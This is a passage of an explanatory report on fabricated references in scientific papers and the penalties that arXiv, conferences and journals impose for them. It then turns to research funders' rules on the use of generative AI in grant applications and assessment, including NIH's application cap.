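Many news reports have cited a different figure, which comes from *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet* by Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026). They audited papers in the Open Access subset of PubMed Central and found that one in 277 of those from the first seven weeks of 2026 had at least one fabricated reference. The rate was one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023.

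Secondary reports differ on which papers the audit covered. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes them as papers in PubMed, a much larger index that includes many articles that aren't free to read. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* correctly names the Open Access subset. The audit included no arXiv preprints.

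One in 277 is probably too low even for the papers it covers. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed number, and they say the 23% they left out were mostly websites, books and similar sources. But an invented article has no PubMed number of its own, so they would have skipped it unless it carried another article's number. This may be largely why Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central works out at more than 25 times as many fabricated references per paper. Zhao and colleagues' estimate is the better guide to the size of the problem, while the *Lancet* letter gives more recent evidence that the problem is growing.

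### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv is the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science. Its volunteer moderators look over submissions but don't systematically check reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references get past them.

On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich (2026), who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced on X that the server had clarified its penalties. arXiv's head at first described the decision as in flux, but its leadership then confirmed to Ars Technica (2026) that this was official policy. Together with later statements, the announcement describes a procedure like this:

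1. A detection program picks out suspicious submissions, or a reader complains about a paper that is already online.
2. Moderators look for "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors didn't check an LLM's output. Dietterich's examples are hallucinated references and comments the chatbot left in the text, such as a note telling the authors to replace made-up numbers in a table with real ones.
3. The chair of the relevant section confirms the evidence, according to The Next Web.
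4. arXiv bans the authors for one year. They can appeal.
5. After the year is up, arXiv accepts their papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them first.

The last step alarmed some researchers more than the ban itself. Preprints are useful mainly because they come out before peer review, so the economics blog Economist Writing Every Day called the requirement essentially a lifetime ban on posting them. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, later described a milder policy to CERN Courier (2026). After the year, an author can ask for reinstatement. arXiv requires peer-reviewed papers "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the ban, and typically lifts the restriction after three such papers.

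Sigurðsson also said that arXiv was enforcing existing policies. It had penalised authors before, but Nature reports that arXiv had no standard penalty for misusing AI until recently, and that it publicised this one as a deterrent.

### Does every co-author get banned?

Dietterich wrote that each author takes full responsibility for everything in a paper, which many people took to mean that arXiv would ban every listed author. Sigurðsson confirmed that arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible, with two exceptions.

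The first is for people who didn't agree to be authors. Adding someone's name without their knowledge is serious misconduct in itself, and arXiv would generally report whoever did it to their institution. The second is for very large collaborations, such as physics teams with thousands of members. arXiv would let the collaboration find and punish whoever posted the paper, though it might suspend that person too.

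ScienceAlert published the objection that banning dozens or hundreds of people would be harsh when only one of them included a fake reference in their own part of the paper. A statistician who joined a medical paper to run one analysis might not recognise a fake article on heart surgery. Still, joint responsibility is easier to defend here than it was when ICML rejected papers because of a co-author's reviewing, since every author can read the reference list before submission.

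### Conferences and journals

ICLR, the machine learning conference, rejects papers without review if the authors used an LLM extensively and didn't disclose it. It also treats hallucinated references as a breach of its code of ethics, whether or not the authors disclosed using AI. As with reviews, ICLR acts only on concrete evidence, so an author who hid her use of an LLM but checked its output carefully would probably avoid a penalty.

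For its 2026 meeting, ICLR had the company GPTZero screen more than 700,000 citations. The software flagged 9,000 for people to check, spread across about 1,000 manuscripts. The organisers told Naddaf and Quill that they had rejected every paper found to contain hallucinated references, but wouldn't say how many.

The Chinese journal *Science Technology and Engineering* went much further in October 2026. According to Yue (岳), it will reject a manuscript with false references, or retract the paper if it is already published. All of its parent society's journals will then refuse the authors' work for three to five years, or permanently in the worst cases. The journal may also inform the authors' employers and funders in writing.

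Its definition of a false reference is also much broader than arXiv's:

| What the author did | How an editor could prove it |
|---|---|
| Cited a work that doesn't exist | Look it up |
| Cited a real work for something it doesn't say | Read the work, then judge whether the author misrepresented it on purpose |
| Listed works they never read | Almost impossible without a confession |
| Copied a citation from another paper as if they had read the original | Difficult, unless they copied a mistake too |

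Researchers did all of these things long before ChatGPT. Citing papers without reading them may be too common for the journal to punish everyone who does it. The journal will probably enforce the first rule most often, because violations of it are much easier to prove. The penalties apply to "all authors involved" (涉事全部作者), which could mean every co-author or only those at fault.

Western publishers mostly decide case by case. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions with hallucinated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors seem minor. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references, and doesn't let those authors resubmit the paper. But journals seldom act once a paper is published. Maxim Topaz told ThePrint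 that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected.

### Can arXiv enforce the ban?

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts it. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he points out that thousands of manuscripts posted on arXiv every year contain hallucinated references. Staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals. If they pursue only a few, the risk of punishment may be too low to deter anyone.

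The number of papers makes this worse. arXiv received about 30,000 papers a month from March to July 2026 and 40,000 in September, and it has nearly 300 moderators, according to 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news site relaying a report in *Nature*.

The work involved can be roughly estimated from ICLR's screening. arXiv preprints have about 30 references each, so 40,000 papers would have 1.2 million. If software flagged them at ICLR's rate, people would have to look up about 15,000 references a month. At five minutes each, that would take nearly 1,300 hours, or about four hours per moderator. This is a lot to ask of volunteers who are already struggling, but about eight full-time staff could do it. The software may be the bigger obstacle. Dietterich says arXiv is testing LLM-based checks but is far from using them, and Sigurðsson says such tools go out of date quickly as authors adapt.

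The main reply to Richardson is that arXiv has chosen an unusually easy offence to prove. The Next Web argues that arXiv can enforce the rule without an AI-detection system because it targets only obvious carelessness. This is only partly right, since arXiv uses a detection program to decide which papers need scrutiny. Moderators still need to find real evidence, but if the program flags second-language writers more often, as older detectors did, moderators will catch more of those writers' fake references and miss more of other people's. Dietterich acknowledged possible bias and invited researchers to study it.

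A ban can also deter people without catching most offenders, as long as obeying it takes little time. Checking 30 references takes perhaps an hour, or a few minutes with a free tool. A researcher who would give up 200 hours of work to avoid a ban should check her references even if the risk of getting caught is only one in 200. This assumes that she has heard of the ban. Dietterich's first post had more than 600,000 views, but many of the people who most need the warning may be new to research. Zhao and colleagues found that about a third of the arXiv papers with hallucinated references had a last author with no earlier publications.

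The ban is less likely to deter paper mills, which can submit under other names. Since January arXiv has made this harder by requiring an institutional email address and either a publication record or an endorsement from an established user.

Others object that the penalty is too severe. The economist Jim Miller compares citing a hallucinated reference to driving slightly over the speed limit, which deserves a ticket, not the death penalty (Grove (2026), in *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*). Dietterich answers that authors who don't check something this simple probably haven't checked other things either.

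That is convincing for a paper with a dozen fake references, but less so for a paper with only one. Naddaf and Quill describe a dental paper that cited a real preprint with a distorted title, the wrong journal and a bad DOI. A co-author said that an LLM had suggested the reference and that the mistake didn't affect the conclusions, and the journal corrected it. A year's ban for everyone on that paper would seem excessive. Dietterich's announcement sets no minimum number of fake references, so authors have to trust moderators to make sensible exceptions. But the more exceptions moderators make, the more they will have to explain why they banned one author and not another.

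### What has happened since May

澎湃新闻 reports that arXiv banned a group of authors in May for hallucinated references, but doesn't say how many. No count of the bans seems to be public.

No one appears to have measured whether the ban reduced fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025 and Topaz and colleagues' in February 2026, both before the announcement. Submissions haven't fallen. In October arXiv began limiting each author to two new papers a month, but it still received 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

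Zhao and colleagues could repeat their study with papers from before and after May 2026, using bioRxiv and SSRN for comparison, though the October limit would complicate this. They would also need to include the manuscripts arXiv rejected, as they did for part of the first study, to tell whether any drop in fabricated references came from deterrence or from filtering.

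## Funders' rules on AI in grant applications and assessment

A grant application describes research that nobody has done yet. A funder can look up its references, as an editor can, but there is often no finished analysis to rerun. Reviewers mostly judge the idea and the writing, and an LLM can produce both. Some funders have responded with rules on how applicants use AI. Others limit how many applications a person can submit, or are changing how they choose which to fund.

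### Two rules in one notice

In a July 2025 notice, NIH announced two rules for grant applications (NIH, 2025). It will not consider an application if all or any section of it is "substantially developed by AI", because NIH does not regard such work as the applicant's original ideas. It also limits each lead researcher to six applications a year. Both rules apply to deadlines from 25 September 2025.

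To enforce the AI rule, NIH has to judge how someone produced a text. It accepts AI help with "limited aspects" of an application, but the notice doesn't define that limit. If a researcher gives an LLM her aims and early results, has it draft the section on why the project matters, and spends an hour rewriting the draft, an official could reasonably decide either way on whether the help was limited. NIH says it uses the latest technology to detect AI text, but the rule is about where the ideas came from.

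NIH can terminate a grant if it later discovers prohibited AI use, but the Office of Research Integrity publishes so few misconduct findings that it is unlikely to handle many such cases. Universities do some of the enforcement. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* has lead researchers certify that the ideas are their own and that AI did not substantially develop any section. Signing makes it harder for a researcher to plead ignorance later, but it doesn't help anyone check whether the certification is true.

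NIH can enforce its cap of six applications per researcher a year by counting them. It introduced the cap after finding evidence that AI tools had enabled lead researchers to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. NIH admitted that few people submit more than six a year, and its *Apply Responsibly* (2025) puts the share at 1.3% of applicants in 2024.

The cap therefore removes few applications. If 13 of 1,000 applicants sent nine applications each and the rest sent an average of 1.5, NIH would receive about 1,600 applications, and the cap would remove 39 of them, or 2.4%. The cap is more useful for stopping the rare person who would send 40, but it can't stop a general rise. If all 1,000 applicants used AI to write three applications each, they would all stay within the cap, and NIH would receive nearly twice as many applications as before.

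### How applications count towards the cap

NIH uses the date of the advisory council meeting that will consider an application after peer review to decide which year the application counts towards, so this may differ from the year of submission. Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026) relays NIH's answers to common questions about this. The 2026 limit covers deadlines from 25 September 2025, and the 2027 limit starts with the deadline of 25 May 2026, so the first year's limit applies to only eight months of deadlines.

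Suppose Grace, who studies kidney disease, applies for these grants:

| Grace's applications | Due | Count towards her cap |
|---|---|---|
| Three new projects that she leads alone | October 2025 | Three for 2026 |
| A second attempt at a rejected project | November 2025 | One for 2026 |
| A new project that she leads jointly with a colleague | February 2026 | One for 2026 (and one for the colleague) |
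| Renewal of an existing grant | March 2026 | One for 2026 |
| A colleague's project on which she is a co-investigator | March 2026 | None |
| A new project that she leads alone | June 2026 | One for 2027 |

By the end of March, Grace has used all six of her applications for 2026, so NIH would refuse another in April. She has led only two that were due since January, but four that were due earlier also count. Ohio State University's summary of the policy counts by submission date, which would have led her to think she had four left. University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132* (2025) agrees with NIH's answers.

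NIH counts an application toward a researcher's limit of six once it passes an administrative check, even if the researcher withdraws it after peer review. A joint application counts toward the limit of every lead researcher, so two colleagues can't double their allowance by signing each other's applications. A researcher who has reached the limit could still ask a colleague who hasn't to lead a seventh project, because NIH doesn't limit how many applications someone can join as a co-investigator.

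### What other funders allow

British funders are more permissive. In June 2026 seven organisations, including Cancer Research UK and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, revised a statement they first published in 2023. Wellcome's *Funders joint statement* lets applicants use generative AI to develop hypotheses, summarise data, compare literature, write code or generate an abstract. They must not use it to generate an application or a section of one "without human involvement". A researcher who spent an hour rewriting an LLM's draft would comply, and one who changed three words might too, because the statement doesn't say how much involvement is enough.

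UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* adds details on disclosure and penalties. The Australian Research Council's April policy (ARC, 2026) sets rules for applicants and assessors. The US National Science Foundation, which funds research in most fields outside medicine, does the same in its *Notice to Research Community*.

| Funder | What applicants may do | What they should disclose | What assessors may do |
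|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Use AI for limited aspects of the application | The 2025 notice doesn't require disclosure | Write critiques without AI |
| UKRI | Use AI widely, but not to generate a section without human involvement | Substantive uses, such as developing hypotheses, but not translation or polishing | Polish the language of a review |
| ARC | Use AI for support, such as testing ideas or improving language | Their AI use, if the ARC asks | Improve the grammar, spelling, formatting and readability of a draft assessment |
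| NSF | Use AI, while taking responsibility for accuracy and originality | NSF encourages them to say how far and how they used it | Use AI only without uploading proposal material to tools NSF hasn't approved |

UKRI promises that disclosing AI use will not affect the assessment of an application, and tells assessors not to speculate about whether an applicant used AI. Many authors don't disclose AI use to journals because they fear it will count against them, and UKRI's promise addresses that fear. NIH's rule reinforces the fear, because an applicant who describes heavy AI use gives the agency a reason to refuse her application.

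Assessors can breach confidentiality even when they use AI only to edit their own writing. Suppose an assessor for the Australian Research Council writes, "The plan to block this protein with an existing malaria drug will fail," and pastes the sentence into ChatGPT to correct the grammar. The sentence reveals the applicant's idea. The council counts ideas as application material, and it treats putting any such material into a public AI tool as a serious breach of confidentiality. The assessor would need to use a private tool or remove the details first.

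Funders find it as hard to detect AI use by assessors as conferences do by reviewers. The Australian Research Council (ARC) asks assessors whether they used AI. If it suspects inappropriate use, it removes the assessment, and it may take further action against the assessor after an investigation. Acting on suspicion makes sense because removing one assessment does the assessor little harm, although the applicant could lose a favourable review to a false alarm. The policy is more permissive than the 2023 policy it replaced. According to the ARC, Australia's main medical research funder released a matching update at the same time.

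UKRI's penalties are at least as heavy as NIH's. It can indefinitely bar a researcher from applying for funding or reviewing applications, terminate their funding and reclaim any unspent money. But it can do so only after someone alleges misconduct and an investigation upholds the allegation at least in part. NIH needed neither step when it delayed payments over missing papers.

### AI text in grant proposals

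The most detailed evidence on AI in proposals comes from *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026). It covers about 5,700 confidential submissions from two large US universities and 131,000 public awards, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals*. The grants started between 2021 and 2025, so researchers must have written almost all of the applications before NIH's rule took effect. The study therefore can't show whether the rule worked, but it helps explain the problem NIH faces.

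Qian and colleagues used word frequencies to estimate what share of the sentences in each abstract an LLM had written or changed. The share rose sharply from 2023. Abstracts for grants starting in 2023 or later fell into two groups, one with almost no AI text and another with roughly 10% to 15%, or two to three sentences in an abstract of 20. NIH would probably not call this substantial development by AI, so a detector sensitive enough to find these applications would mostly find uses that the agency allows. However, the rest of an application may contain more AI text than its abstract.

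The team also tested whether proposals with more AI text were less original. Using a program that represents each abstract's meaning as a list of numbers, they measured how far it was from the abstracts the same agency had funded the year before. Among grants to the same researcher, an increase in AI use from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a drop in the originality ranking of about five percentile points for NSF awards and four for NIH awards.

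The similarity of LLM prose doesn't fully explain this. When Qian and colleagues had an LLM rewrite abstracts from 2021, the abstracts' average originality score hardly changed. But the study doesn't prove that AI makes ideas less original, because a researcher might rely on an LLM more when she is short of time or proposing a safe continuation of earlier work.

At NIH, the same change in AI use was associated with an increase of about four percentage points in the chance of funding. For a researcher who would normally have a 20% chance, an increase to 24% is large enough to be tempting. NSF showed no detectable difference. NIH awards with more AI text also led to about 5% more papers in the first year or two, but not to detectably more highly cited ones. If AI use caused the higher success rate, NIH is asking applicants to give up an advantage under a rule it can rarely enforce.

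### Record numbers of applications

Twelve funders around the world received on average 57% more applications in 2025 than in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that applications for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships rose by 142%. The share of applications below the quality threshold fell from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025.

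Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who published the analysis in *Nature*, said it was not yet possible to establish how much of this was due to AI. *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding*, from RoRI, the institute that Wilsdon directs, describes a plausible mechanism, warning that AI agents can write and submit proposals at almost no extra cost. This gives reviewers more to read, and because the agents improve weak proposals more than excellent ones, reviewers also find it harder to tell the two apart.

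A shortage of money can also increase applications, since people whose proposals are rejected tend to try again. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications to UKRI rose by more than 80% over seven years while the number of grants it funded halved. An applicant's average chance of success would therefore have fallen by more than 70% over that period, much of which was before ChatGPT existed.

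Applications to NIH have kept rising under the cap. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications for the May 2026 council meetings. By September, the agency had more than 35,000 under review for January 2027, and small businesses' applications had not yet arrived.

The numbers might have risen even faster without the cap, so this doesn't prove that it failed. NIH also made fewer research awards in 2025, and fewer again in 2026, according to AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (2026), a blog post by the pseudonymous researcher DrugMonkey, says success rates dropped from about 20% to 13% in 2025, largely because of a change to multi-year funding. Many applicants with good scores then reapplied the next year.

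Peer review has become less thorough as a result. After the government shutdown in autumn 2025, NIH had to reschedule missed review meetings and expected nearly 100,000 applications over the fiscal year, according to an agency message relayed by UCF (2025). As an emergency measure, it cut the share of applications that most panels discuss from about half to 30–35%, and it has since extended the change because of the volume of applications. Applications in the middle third can still win funding, but panels do not discuss them.

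### Does the cap hurt honest researchers?

A cap on applications also affects careful researchers who badly need money, and it becomes harsher as success rates fall. If each application has a 20% chance, a researcher who sends six has a 74% chance of winning at least one grant. At 13%, her chance is only 57%, and she would need ten applications to get back to about 74%. These figures assume that the outcomes are independent, but a researcher whose first five applications fail may have a problem that also affects the sixth. Still, someone whose staff will lose their jobs without a grant has a good reason to send more than six, with or without AI.

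The main reply is that reviewers have limited time, so a seventh application from one laboratory takes attention away from someone else's first. The European Research Council, which funds researchers across Europe, made this case in an April letter that doesn't mention AI. ERC (2026) explained that its 91 panels worked well with 50 to 150 proposals each, but some now had more than 250. It had already added panel members, and a panel that grows too large stops working as a group. If a panel meets for 40 hours over a week, it can spend 24 minutes on each of 100 proposals, but less than ten minutes on each of 250.

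The European Research Council had first asked researchers to think carefully about whether their proposals were ready, which had little effect. So it announced that unsuccessful applicants would have to wait an extra year before reapplying. More than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter arguing that the rule would penalise good proposals, favour safe ideas over bold ones, and do most harm to young researchers and those from countries with weaker funding systems. According to The Transmitter's *European Research Council backtracks on stricter grant resubmission rules*, the council dropped the extra year for 2027 less than two weeks after announcing it.

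The neuroscientist Bart De Strooper told The Transmitter that the underlying problem was too little money. With a larger budget, fewer rejected applicants would reapply, but the panels would still have only a week for each meeting.

NIH's cap is easier to defend than the European rule. It lets everyone apply with their six best ideas, whereas the European rule would have shut people out for longer because they had failed once. According to NIH's 2024 figures, the cap also affected very few people. That could change if success rates stay near 13%, and NIH could then reasonably raise the limit. But it would also need more reviewers, or its panels would have to discuss an even smaller share of applications.

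### Changing how funders choose

Rees and Wilsdon call bans on AI-written applications "impossible to enforce". They want funders to rely less on written proposals and more on the track records of researchers and their teams, and to use AI to compare candidates and draw up a shortlist. A track record is harder to fake than a proposal, but relying on it would favour established researchers over newcomers with few publications, and AI can also help people publish more papers.

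UKRI is introducing eight changes to assessment from October 2026, partly in response to generative AI. One is to interview applicants for some higher-risk awards, or verify them in person in some other way. UKRI forbids applicants to use generative AI during interviews, and a researcher who doesn't understand her own proposal should struggle to answer questions about it, however she wrote it. Interviews take a lot of time, so they suit large awards better than small ones.

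Another change is wider use of distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of applications. In a pilot, this cut the time between the deadline and the decision by 53% to 65%, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*. Those figures don't measure whether the best proposals won. Applicants may also be tempted to mark down their rivals or have an LLM write their reviews.

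UKRI will also test whether its own staff can reject weak applications before peer review, and whether AI could help with assessment. It will start by comparing AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. Chemistry World reports that UKRI is opening up data from as many as 2,000 proposals to study this. The test is safe for applicants because the decisions are already final. But an AI that agrees with past panels may only be reproducing their preference for certain kinds of project. If AI-assisted proposals also resemble recently funded work, as Qian and colleagues found, using AI to both write and assess proposals could make funding even more conservative.

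Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reports that a network of academics running a UKRI-funded call in cybersecurity used AI to reject half the proposals before anyone had read them. In their joint statement three months earlier, UKRI and the other British funders had said that human oversight underpinned their final funding decisions. The network had not signed that statement, but the AI's rejections were presumably final for the applicants.
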